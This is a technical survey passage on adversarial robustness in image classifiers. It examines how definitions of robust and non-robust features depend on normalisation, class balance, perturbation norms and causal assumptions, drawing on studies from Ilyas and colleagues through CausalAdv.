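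Ilyas and colleagues built a "robust" dataset in which only the features used by an adversarially trained network were meant to predict the label. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until the network's second-to-last layer responded to it as it did to the training image, then gave it the training image's label. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, a standard network trained on the new images had a robust accuracy of 42.2% against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also shifted the average output of other networks trained on the same images. Crawford and colleagues concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged, because features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset.

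If features depend on the learner, one could require a useful feature to help many kinds of learner, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They define a feature as a filter that turns an image into another image. They train a network on the filtered images, fit a linear classifier to the network's outputs, and divide the resulting accuracy by the accuracy from unfiltered images. They do this for ordinary classification and for three methods that learn without labels: matching altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. The feature's usefulness is the lowest of the four ratios. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones, although the two are almost equally useful for ordinary classification.

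Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that work only for one type of learning. But the low score may also arise because training without labels does not particularly favor preserving a faint signal that is useful only for predicting the label. The score also depends on which methods are included. Because it is the minimum across them, adding a method can lower it but never raise it.

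Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by building synthetic data whose features they choose in advance. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* uses robust features with a large amplitude and a greater number of non-robust features with a small amplitude. Amplitude is a sensible criterion for single coordinates because noise does not affect the sign of robust usefulness. But this criterion does not determine how to sort the features of a natural dataset, and the paper describes its own scheme as an approximation.

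### Averages and units

The earlier coordinate with rare large values showed that a feature can stay robustly useful on average even when an attack reverses its sign on most inputs. The verdict on such a feature can also depend on its units. Suppose the classes are equally common, the product of label and feature is 10 on a tenth of each class and 1 on the rest, and an attack lowers this product by 1.5 on every input. Under attack, the product is 8.5 on a tenth of the inputs and −0.5 on the rest. Its average is 0.4, or 0.12 after dividing by the feature's standard deviation of 3.3, so the feature is robust.

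Clipping the feature to the range [−1, 1] leaves its sign unchanged on every input, attacked or not, so a classifier that uses the sign makes identical decisions. But label times feature is now 1 on all unmodified inputs, while under attack it is 1 on a tenth of them and −0.5 on the rest. The average under attack is −0.35, so the feature has become non-robust. Setting the mean to zero and the variance to one removes the effect of linear changes of units, but not of nonlinear changes such as clipping. The accuracy-based definition of Tsilivis and Kempe avoids this problem, since accuracy falls from 100% to 10% under attack with or without clipping.

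Normalisation also makes a feature's score depend on the data distribution used to scale it. When the noise in coordinate $x_2$ rose from 0.05 to 0.2, its usefulness fell from 0.89 to 0.45, but only because the feature was rescaled to the noisier data. Strictly speaking, rescaling makes it a different feature. With the old divisor, its usefulness would have remained 0.89. Comparisons of scores across datasets therefore need to state whether the feature was rescaled for each dataset or kept the same divisor.

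When Engstrom and colleagues wanted to compare the layers of different networks, they used a ratio that needs no separate normalisation:

$$R(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x_1}\big[\max_{x'} \|f(x')-f(x_1)\|_2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{x_1,x_2}\big[\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|_2\big]}.$$

In this formula $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two randomly chosen images, and $x'$ ranges over a small neighbourhood of $x_1$. The numerator is how far an attack can move the layer's output, and the denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two images. In the earlier example, the ratio is 0.12 for the large, noisy coordinate and 1.56 for the faint, clean one, so an attack can move the faint coordinate further than the typical gap between two inputs. The ratio still depends on the dataset through its denominator, and it does not use the label.

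*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) takes a similar approach to natural corruptions such as fog and blur. It defines a feature's robustness by a normalised measure of how much a corruption distorts the feature, and considers the effect on predictions separately. This avoids the problem of rare large products of label and feature, but does not distinguish a harmless change in the feature from one that changes the prediction.

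### Unequal classes and more than two classes

When one class is more common than the other, centring can make a feature's robust usefulness negative even if the feature predicts the label perfectly. Suppose a coordinate equals the label exactly and the adversary can change it by up to 0.5. With equally common classes, its usefulness is 1 and its robust usefulness is 0.5. If 90% of inputs belong to class $+1$, the coordinate has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the normalised feature is $(x-0.8)/0.6$. Its usefulness is then 0.6, and the attack subtracts $0.5/0.6 = 0.83$, which gives a robust usefulness of −0.23.

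The coordinate has gone from robust to non-robust, although neither its relation to the label nor the adversary has changed. The sign of the original coordinate still gives the correct label on every attacked input, because the attack cannot bring the coordinate closer to zero than 0.5. A classifier can undo the centring with its constant $b$, but the definition scores the feature without that constant. In general, if a share $p$ of inputs belongs to one class, no feature's usefulness can exceed $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a fixed threshold for "useful" becomes harder to reach as the classes become less balanced.

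This is a practical concern for any dataset with many classes. Ilyas and colleagues wrote that their two-class framework extends "straightforwardly" to more classes, but they did not explain how. Labeling one CIFAR-10 class $+1$ and the other nine $-1$ gives the same 90/10 split as in the example.

Goh needed a multi-class definition of a robust feature to measure leakage, and offered two. The first counts a feature as robust if its robust usefulness is at least zero for at least one class, with $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.25. The second counts a feature as robust if it comes from a model whose predictions stay the same under all such changes for at least 80% of test images. The definitions are not equivalent, since a model can be stable overall while one of its features is fragile, as $g_1$ and $g_2$ show. Goh avoided choosing between them by using ten linear features that met both.

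*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses an attack that maximises the loss of the whole classifier instead of trying to reverse one feature, so whether a feature counts as robust depends on the classifier being attacked. If the classifier uses only $x_1$, the adversary has no reason to change $x_2$, which stays correlated with its class and counts as robust. If the classifier uses both, $x_2$ is non-robust.

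The medical datasets in that work also have classes of unequal size, so it reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. A network trained only on perturbed images with random target labels reached 59.24% on tissue images, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays used to detect pneumonia, where chance is 50%. With random targets, some of this accuracy may come from robust patterns that leaked into the perturbations.

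### Labels after the attack

Robust usefulness multiplies the feature's value at $x+\delta$ by the label of $x$, which assumes that no allowed perturbation changes the true label. This assumption is easy to defend for small perturbations of photographs, and Ilyas and colleagues relied on the fact that people still recognise the original class.

The definition fails when inputs lie close to a real boundary between the classes. Let an image's brightness be spread evenly between −1 and 1, and let the label be the sign of the brightness. With a budget of 0.2, an adversary can turn a slightly bright image into a slightly dark one. A feature that measures brightness then correctly changes sign, but the definition counts this as an error. The feature still counts as robust, because its robust usefulness, which is an average over all images, is 0.52. With a budget of 0.6, its robust usefulness falls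 to −0.17, and the definition classifies it as non-robust even though it determines the label.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *ironing out the squiggles* questions the assumption that every point within some distance of a labelled example should inherit its label, in a case where the labels are human judgements of how good a situation is. Asking people to label the perturbed points directly would avoid the assumption, but the commenter notes that this would be slow and costly, and that human judgement may also have adversarial examples.

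### One class against everything else

One-class classification, also called anomaly detection, means recognising one kind of input and rejecting everything else. The label $-1$ then covers an open-ended collection of inputs, many of them unlike anything in the training set. Since usefulness is an average over a fixed distribution, a feature's usefulness depends on which anomalies that distribution includes.

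In *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied small classifiers that separate drones from other objects. They froze three image networks pretrained on a large photo collection and trained a new classification head on each. The training set had 328 drone images and 328 images of birds, bald eagles and airliners. The test set added objects that were not in the training set, including airships, jeeps and trucks.

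They then ran the random-target version of the relabelling experiment, with drone and non-drone as the two labels. Their measure was average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which is 0.5 for random guessing on the relabelled data. These are the scores on the airliner part of the perturbed test set, for three $\ell_\infty$ budgets:

| Network | $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | $\varepsilon = 4/255$ |
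|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-small (3 million parameters) | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.811 |
| EfficientNetB0 (5.3 million) | 0.494 | 0.484 | 0.647 |
| ResNet18 (11 million) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.843 |

Lau and colleagues concluded that the smallest and largest networks had learned useful non-robust features, while EfficientNetB0 had learned fragile features that were useless for the task. They saw no link between the kind of features a network learned and its size or robustness.

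Usefulness in the original sense concerns unmodified inputs, so a high score on perturbed test images does not establish it. Such a score shows that the attack adds a consistent pattern that a new classifier can recognise, but ordinary pictures of drones may not contain that pattern. On unmodified images of drones and birds, where random guessing gives 0.256, a ResNet18 classifier with normal training scored 0.975. After training on perturbed images, it scored 0.224 for a budget of 0.5, 0.475 for 0.25 and 0.496 for 4/255. At the largest budget, then, the classifier learned nothing useful about real drones and birds, even from ResNet18's perturbations. At the smaller budgets it learned something, though leakage is again possible because the labels were random, and the results come from only three runs on a small dataset.

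The large perturbation budgets are a further difficulty. Lau and colleagues chose them because the $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.25 from the original experiments had little effect on their classifiers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 lets an adversary turn every photograph into the same uniform grey, in which nobody could recognise a drone. Any feature then has the same value for both classes, so if the classes are equally common, no feature can have positive robust usefulness.

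## How the verdict depends on the perturbations allowed

Whether a feature is robust depends on the perturbation set as well as the feature. An adversary can reverse some features by changing every pixel slightly but not by changing only a few pixels, and the opposite is true of other features. Goh's formula for linear features shows how large this effect can be.

### Two directions in a CIFAR-10 image

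We can compare two linear features of a CIFAR-10 image, each a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values with a weight vector of Euclidean length 1. The first puts a weight of $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$ on every pixel value, so it measures overall brightness. The second puts a weight of 1 on a single pixel value and 0 on the rest.

An attack can shift each sum by up to $\varepsilon$ times the dual norm of its weights. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 55.4 for brightness and 1 for the single pixel value. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the dual norm is 1 for both. For $\ell_1$ attacks, whose size is the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, which is 0.018 for brightness and 1 for the single pixel value.

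Suppose both features have class means of ±0.3. A feature is then non-robust when the attack can shift it by more than 0.3.

| Attack | Shift in brightness | Shift in single pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, size 8/255 | 1.74 (non-robust) | 0.03 (robust) |
| $\ell_2$, size 0.5 | 0.5 (non-robust) | 0.5 (non-robust) |
| $\ell_1$, size 0.5 | 0.009 (robust) | 0.5 (non-robust) |

The features and the data are the same in every row. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 would make both features robust, so every combination of verdicts is possible.

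The best $\ell_1$ attack on a linear feature changes the pixel value with the largest weight, and moves on to others only if that value reaches the end of its range. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether $\ell_1$ attacks on real networks need to change individual pixel values so much. They kept the $\ell_1$ budget at 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet photographs, and also capped the change to each pixel value. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and network with standard training, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's success.

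One $\ell_1$ attack on a CIFAR-100 network still succeeded about 98% of the time with an added $\ell_\infty$ cap of 2/255. Under that cap and an $\ell_1$ limit of 4, a change has an $\ell_2$ size of at most $\sqrt{4 \times 2/255} = 0.18$, so it also fits within the common budgets of 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ and 0.5 for $\ell_2$. Whatever the attack exploits is therefore fragile under all three norms, and the choice of norm may matter less for standard networks than the two directions suggest. The cap's effect on the attack varied more among adversarially trained networks.

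### When robustness to one attack excludes robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that on some data no classifier can withstand both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks. They used a distribution from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, in which the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and

$$x_0 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p_0 \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0, \end{cases} \qquad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal{N}(y\eta, 1), \qquad \eta = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

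Coordinate $x_0$ agrees with the label with probability $p_0\ge 0.5$. The other $d$ coordinates are independent, and each has a small class mean $\eta$ and noise with standard deviation 1. The constant $\alpha$ determines how well their sum predicts the label.

With $p_0 = 0.95$, $\alpha = 2$ and $d = 10{,}000$, the class means of the weak coordinates are ±0.02. These are the accuracies of two simple classifiers under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $2\eta = 0.04$ and an $\ell_1$ attack of size 2:

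| Classifier | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_1$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_0$ | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of $x_1+\dots+x_d$ | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The theorem covers every classifier, including nonlinear ones. For these two budgets, the average of the two error rates is at least 1/2, which is the average for a classifier that always answers +1. So a classifier with 90% accuracy under one attack can have at most 10% under the other.

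The proof uses one specific attack of each type. The $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts $2y\eta$ from every weak coordinate, which gives those coordinates the distribution of the opposite class and leaves $x_0$ alone. The $\ell_1$ attack reverses the sign of $x_0$ and leaves the weak coordinates alone. An input of class +1 after the $\ell_\infty$ attack therefore has the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the $\ell_1$ attack, because in both cases $x_0$ looks like class +1 and the weak coordinates look like class −1. If a classifier answers +1 on a share $q$ of inputs from this distribution, it is right on a share $q$ of those from class +1 and $1-q$ of those from class −1. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 1, and its accuracies under the worst allowed attacks add up to at most 1.

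The choice of norm matters because reversing $x_0$ takes a change of size 2 in every $\ell_p$ norm, but reversing all the weak coordinates takes a change of size $2\alpha d^{1/p-1/2}$. As $d$ grows, the size of the second change shrinks towards zero in $\ell_\infty$, stays at $2\alpha$ in $\ell_2$ and grows in $\ell_1$.

Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for small rotations and translations, which they modelled as moving $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions among the weak coordinates. A classifier that relies on $x_0$ can no longer identify its position, and one that ignores those positions is vulnerable to the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The average error is at least $1/2 - O(1/\sqrt{N})$, so it approaches the error of random guessing as $N$ grows.

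### Training against several attacks

Real images show a milder conflict. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks against $\ell_\infty$ changes of 4/255, against $\ell_1$ changes of 2000/255 (about 7.8), or against whichever of the two did more damage to each image. They measured these accuracies on 1,000 test images:

| Attack used in training | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$ | Either attack |
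|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| $\ell_1$ | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| The more damaging one | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If the two perturbation sets excluded each other as in the theorem, a network's $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ accuracies could not add up to more than 100%. In the last row they add up to 128%, so the two sets do not exclude each other on CIFAR-10 at these budgets. Some conflict remains, however. Without any, one network could have withstood both attacks on up to 66.2% of images, five points more than the best network did.

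The conflict was sharper on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Perturbations were limited to a size of 0.3 in $\ell_\infty$, 10 in $\ell_1$ and 2 in $\ell_2$. A network trained only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks had 91.1% accuracy against them but 12.1% against $\ell_1$ attacks. The best network trained on all three attack types withstood every attack on only 52.4% of images.

The first layer of the $\ell_\infty$-trained network explains part of this. It responds mainly to how far a pixel value exceeds 0.3 or 0.7. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, so an $\ell_\infty$ change of 0.3 rarely moves one across a threshold, but an $\ell_1$ adversary can change a few pixels by enough to cross. The thresholded pixel is thus a learned feature that is stable under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations but fragile under $\ell_1$ perturbations. Attacks that follow the gradient underestimate this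 fragility because the gradient is zero below the threshold. Tramèr and Boneh's own gradient-based $\ell_1$ attack left accuracy at 66.9%, whereas a search that ignored gradients cut it to 15.0%.

An adversary may also combine perturbation types, for instance by using half of each budget. For a linear feature, combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes in this way is no more effective than using the stronger type alone, because the resulting shift is a weighted average of the shifts each type produces separately. On the CIFAR-10 network trained against both types, combining them lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Combining $\ell_\infty$ changes with rotations and translations lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0%, on a network trained against those two types.

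Zhang and Wang (2026) still found the conflict seven years later. In *Robust CurveMoE*, they trained one network against $\ell_1$ attacks and another against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, then trained a curved path of intermediate networks between their parameters. Networks near each end did best against the attack used to train that end, and accuracy against $\ell_2$ attacks peaked in between. Their final system combines parts of several networks from the path and chooses among them for each input.

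On CIFAR-100, it had accuracies of 28.4% against $\ell_1$, 36.5% against $\ell_2$ and 19.7% against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and it withstood all three on 18.2% of images. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, it withstood all three on 39.7%, two percentage points more than the best earlier method tested. When it withstood the hardest attack on an image, it nearly always withstood the others too. Tramèr and Boneh had seen the same pattern in 2019, although their theorem describes the opposite.

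In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), accuracy under combined $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks improved with more training images and with a stronger class signal. More training images could not help if robustness to one perturbation set ruled out robustness to another, because the theorem holds for every classifier, regardless of how much data it is trained on.

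*Auto-ART* (2026) reports that ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lost an average of 23.5 percentage points when the test changed from $\ell_\infty$ attacks to the worst of several norms. The $\ell_1$ attack was consistently the most damaging for $\ell_\infty$-trained models. Such comparisons depend on the budget given to each norm, and there is no agreed way to compare an $\ell_1$ budget of 12 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255.

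### Raising the budget

For a linear feature, robust usefulness falls at a constant rate as $\varepsilon$ grows. With $\mu = \mathbb{E}[yx]$ as before, it reaches zero at the critical budget

$$\varepsilon^*(f) = \frac{a^\top\mu}{\|a\|_*}.$$

Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the critical budget is $0.3/55.4 = 0.0054$, or 1.4/255, for the brightness feature and 0.3, or 76.5/255, for the single pixel value. Any budget between the two makes brightness non-robust and leaves the pixel value robust. Each feature in a dataset has its own critical budget, so raising $\varepsilon$ makes features non-robust one by one. A non-robust feature, linear or not, cannot become robust again as $\varepsilon$ grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

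Every useful linear feature is robust when $\varepsilon$ is small enough and non-robust when it is large enough. The highest critical budget of any linear feature is $\|\mu\|$, measured in the adversary's norm. At that budget the adversary can add $-y\mu$ to every input, which moves both class means to zero. If the classes are equally common and differ only in their means, the attacked inputs then have the same distribution in both classes, and no classifier can do better than chance. In the earlier example, where the class means are ±1 for $x_1$ and ±0.1 for $x_2$, $x_2$ becomes non-robust above $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $x_1$ above $\varepsilon = 1$, which is also the budget at which the attack can make the classes identical.

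Well before that, an attack can change the true class of some inputs, and adversarial training then penalises a network for predicting the new class. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $\|\mu\|$, the best linear classifier under the earlier linear loss gives every feature a weight of zero. The term "non-robust" then covers the patterns that define the class as well as the faint ones.

The budget at which this happens depends on the image and the norm. With an $\ell_1$ budget of 10, an adversary can turn ten black MNIST pixels white, which may be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. The definition of Ilyas and colleagues allows for these differences because the perturbation set $\Delta(x)$ can vary from input to input, but most experiments use the same $\varepsilon$ for every image.

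### Human convention or fact about the data

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally human phenomenon". They argued that standard training favours any predictive pattern, so the features an adversary exploits are only "non-robust under a human-selected notion of similarity". They made the same point with a model of Gaussian data, where vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the adversary's norm and the shape of the data. On this reading, whether a feature counts as robust depends on human choices, and a network's use of non-robust features is not an error.

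But their definition requires only "some specified set" of perturbations. Given that set, the feature and the data distribution, robust usefulness is a definite number, and its sign doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. For example, the brightness feature has a critical $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1.4/255 whether or not anyone considers $\ell_\infty$ changes important.

The two readings are compatible, since people choose the perturbation set and the data then determine the result. People can still dispute whether some choices are better than others. A norm only roughly approximates what people see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, makes the norm and the radius part of the definition of an adversarial example, and defends the usual norms as mathematically explicit, not as perfect models of perception. In some of Shirian and colleagues' ImageNet tests, capping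 the change to each pixel value brought the attacked image closer to the original on two learned measures of visual similarity, even with the same $\ell_1$ budget.

Because robustness depends on the chosen norm, a feature can be non-robust and still be easy for people to understand. This also weakens a stronger claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that non-robust features are incomprehensible to people. Overall brightness, for example, is easy to understand but non-robust under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 if the classes differ by only a few brightness steps. The definition measures how small a change can reverse a feature, and people may understand a feature even if they would not notice that change.

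Some comparisons hold under every $\ell_p$ norm. A single coordinate has a dual norm of 1 in all of them, so the large coordinate $x_1$ always has a higher critical budget than the faint $x_2$. This ranking still depends on counting a change of a given size equally in both coordinates. If the adversary could change $x_1$ by twenty times as much as $x_2$, $x_1$ would become non-robust first. Pixels share a scale, so equal treatment is a natural choice for them, but in a medical record someone has to decide how many years of age count as much as one unit of blood pressure.

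## Defining vulnerability by causes instead of correlations

Usefulness and robust usefulness are averages over data, so they don't depend on why a feature is correlated with the label. A road in the background may predict "truck" about as well as the truck's own shape. Causal accounts of adversarial examples distinguish these two kinds of feature, and claim that networks are vulnerable because they rely on parts of the image that don't determine the label.

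These accounts use causal graphs, diagrams in which each node is a variable and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, built one for adversarial examples. They divide everything that produces an image $X$ into two hidden variables. Content $C$ is whatever matters for the label, such as an object's shape, and style $S$ is everything else, such as texture or lighting. The core of the graph is

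$$S \to X \leftarrow C \to Y.$$

Content $C$ and style $S$ both cause the image $X$, but only content causes the label $Y$, and $C$ and $S$ are independent in the graph. The network receives a perturbed image $\tilde X = X + E$, where the perturbation $E$ depends on the image, the label and the network's parameters $\theta$. Setting $E=0$ gives the natural distribution, and choosing $E$ to maximise the network's loss gives what Zhang, Gong and colleagues call the adversarial distribution.

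### How style becomes informative about the label

Style and label are independent in this graph, but they become linked once the image is known. Suppose an object is light or dark ($C=+1$ or $-1$), the lighting is bright or dim ($S=+1$ or $-1$), and a pixel on the object has brightness $C+S$. The label is the object's shade, so $Y=C$. Over all images, the lighting gives no information about the label. But if the pixel's brightness is 0, $C$ and $S$ must have opposite signs, so bright lighting means a dark object.

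Training encourages a network to use this link. From the first pixel alone, a classifier can get at most 75% of the labels right, because a brightness of 0 is ambiguous. If a second pixel shows only the lighting, with brightness $S$, the first pixel minus the second is exactly $C$. A negative weight on the second pixel therefore improves accuracy, even though that pixel has a usefulness of zero. It also helps the adversary, since an $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ can now shift the output by $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

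Zhang, Gong and colleagues go further and claim that a network can do well by fitting the association between style and label even if it drops the content. They cite the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues as support. Their own graph rules this out because it makes $S$ independent of $Y$, so any mean-zero feature that depends only on style satisfies $\mathbb{E}[Y f(S)] = \mathbb{E}[Y]\,\mathbb{E}[f(S)] = 0$. The network trained on relabelled images in that experiment scored far above chance on ordinary images, so it must have learned something correlated with their class.

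A hidden common cause of content and style would remove the difficulty. *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (2025) includes one in its graph of spurious correlation. If people mostly photograph trucks on roads, a feature that measures only the road is useful for predicting the label "truck", even though the road doesn't cause the label.

### From the link to vulnerability

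To find where the natural and adversarial distributions differ, Zhang, Gong and colleagues write the probability of a label given an image as a sum over styles $s$:

$$P(Y|X)=\sum_s P(s|X)\,P(Y|X,s), \qquad P_\theta(Y|\tilde X)=\sum_s P_\theta(s|\tilde X)\,P_\theta(Y|\tilde X,s).$$

The first factor in each sum is the probability of a style given the image, and the second is the probability of the label given both. They argue that an attack hardly affects the first factor, because a drastic style change would be visible and norm-bounded perturbations are meant to be imperceptible. The difference must then come from the second factor, the association between label and style. They conclude that networks are vulnerable because they rely on this spurious association, and that adversarial examples are therefore a phenomenon of the model and not merely a human one.

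But these sums are valid for any variable in place of $S$, so they can't show by themselves that style is responsible. With content instead, the expansion is $\sum_c P(c|X)\,P(Y|X,c)$. If content determines the label, an attack can't alter the second factor, and the whole difference comes from the first, the content inferred from the image, so by the same reasoning content would be responsible.

The remark about imperceptible perturbations also makes it harder to equate style with non-robust features. If an attack leaves the style of an image almost unchanged, it reverses only a network's estimate of the style. It can reverse the network's estimate of the content in the same way, so that the network labels a cat as a dog although the image still shows a cat.

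### Training on the causal account

The method in *CausalAdv* tries to make the label's relation to the image, and to the image and style together, the same under attack as without one. In practice it minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(h(X+E_{adv}),Y\big)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(X),Y\big)+\lambda\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\mu(X+E_{adv})),Y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}\big(g(\mu(X)),Y\big)\Big].$$

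CE is the cross-entropy classification loss, and $h$ is the network. A second classifier $g$ shares the network's internal representation but receives only an estimate $\mu$ of the style. The constants $\gamma$, $\lambda$ and $\beta$ weight the terms. Setting $\gamma=\lambda=0$ gives ordinary adversarial training.

Style is unobserved, so Zhang, Gong and colleagues estimate it from the representation. They treat the linear combinations that feed the main classifier's outputs as content, and combinations uncorrelated with those as style. If the representation is Gaussian, the two estimates are independent, as the graph requires. But this procedure counts whatever the classifier uses as content, including the road if the classifier uses it to recognise trucks.

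They tested two versions on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. CausalAdv-M adds the style terms to adversarial training, and CausalAdv-T adds them to TRADES, a variant that also penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning. The first two columns are for a ResNet-18, and the last is for a larger WRN-34-10.

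| Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.6% | 51.9% | 49.6% |
| CausalAdv-M | 80.4% | 54.4% | 51.6% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 53.6% | 52.5% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.2% | 54.6% | 54.1% |

In 2021, 54.1% was competitive with the best comparable result cited in the paper, 53.7%. The gains of one to three points are real, but they are weak evidence for the causal explanation, because extra loss terms can help simply by reducing overfitting. The ResNet-18 results in the table are from the best point in training. By the end of training, accuracy under PGD had fallen to 46.4% with adversarial training but was still 51.8% with CausalAdv-M, so much of the benefit came from preventing a late decline.

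Later, in *CausalDiff*, Zhang and Chen (2024) kept the distinction but used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to separate factors that cause the label from those that don't. They reported an average accuracy of 86.4% on CIFAR-10 across various attacks the defence was not designed for. This average is not comparable with the AutoAttack figures.

### The adversarial change as an instrument

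A different approach is to look for causal features inside a network that has already had adversarial training. Kim, Lee and Ro (2023) do this in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, using a method from economics called instrumental-variable regression. Their example is the effect of education on earnings. Ability may raise both, so the correlation between education and earnings may exaggerate the effect. David Card used distance to the nearest college as an instrument, because it affects how much education people get but presumably doesn't affect their earnings in any other way. Differences in education that come from distance would then not reflect differences in ability.

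In the network, the treatment $T$ (the counterpart of education) is the output of the last convolutional layer for an attacked image, $F_{adv}$. The instrument is the change that the attack causes in that layer:

$$Z = F_{adv} - F_{natural}.$$

The outcome should be the "causal features", the part of the representation that leads to the correct prediction in spite of the attack. An estimator $h$ should satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\text{outcome}-h(T)\mid Z]=0$, so its errors can't be predicted from the instrument. To enforce this, Kim and colleagues train $h$ against a second network, $g$, which is trained to find feature changes that make $h$ fail. Because causal features can't be observed either, they measure the error of $h$ by how well the rest of the network predicts the true label from the output of $h$.

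They found that the combination $F_{natural}+h(Z)$ gave much higher accuracy than the attacked features, while the features produced by $g$ gave lower accuracy. Images generated to match the causal features looked like the correct object. However, the combination includes the features of the unattacked image, so a large improvement over the attacked features is not evidence that $h$ captures anything causal. If $h$ returned zero, the accuracy would equal that on clean images, which was 78.5% for one CIFAR-10 network, compared with 44.8% under attack.

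The method also assumes that the instrument is related to the treatment, is independent of the errors in the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The first assumption holds, with correlations between $Z$ and $T$ of 0.7 to 0.9. For the second, Kim and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks are partly robust, but this doesn't test independence from unobserved errors.

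For the third, they fed $Z$ alone into the rest of the network and got 0.0% accuracy. They took this to mean that $Z$ carries no direct information about the label. But guessing without any information would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. If the predictions are never right, $Z$ does carry information about the label, because each prediction rules out one class. This is expected, since the adversary uses the label to choose the perturbation. With two classes and a linear feature, the worst attack always shifts the feature away from the label's sign, so the direction of the shift reveals the label exactly. The instrument therefore depends on the outcome, as distance from a college would if it were chosen for each person after looking at their earnings.

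Kim and colleagues then trained new networks to keep their attacked features close to the estimated causal ones. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points for all five training methods and three architectures they tried. As with *CausalAdv*, this approach can work even if the causal interpretation is wrong.

### Causal but fragile, spurious but robust

*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) claims that models that rely on non-causal features are vulnerable both to changes in the data's source and to adversarial manipulation, and that relying on causal mechanisms defends against both. A small example shows that the second claim can be false.

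Suppose the label $y$ is whether an X-ray shows a broken bone, with the two classes equally common. The fracture is a hairline, and the feature that measures it equals $0.1y$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.05, like the faint coordinate $x_2$ in the earlier example. A bright marker in the corner, +1 or −1, identifies the scanner. The marker agrees with the label for 90% of patients because one scanner is in the emergency department. The adversary can change each feature by up to 0.2.

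| Feature used | No attack | Under attack | Hospital where scanner and label are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Marker | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The fracture feature is causal in the sense of *CausalAdv*, since it measures the content that determines the label, yet it is non-robust, just as $x_2$ was. The marker is style, and its robust usefulness is 0.6. Under the linear adversarial loss, the best classifier ignores the fracture and relies on the marker. (The graph in *CausalAdv* would require the marker to be independent of the label. It would then be useless, but the attack still couldn't reverse it.)

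Causal features and adversarial robustness protect against different changes. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues that causes of the label stay predictive when the environment changes, for example when a model moves to another hospital. Adversarial robustness concerns small changes to the pixels within one environment, and a cause of the label may affect those pixels only slightly.

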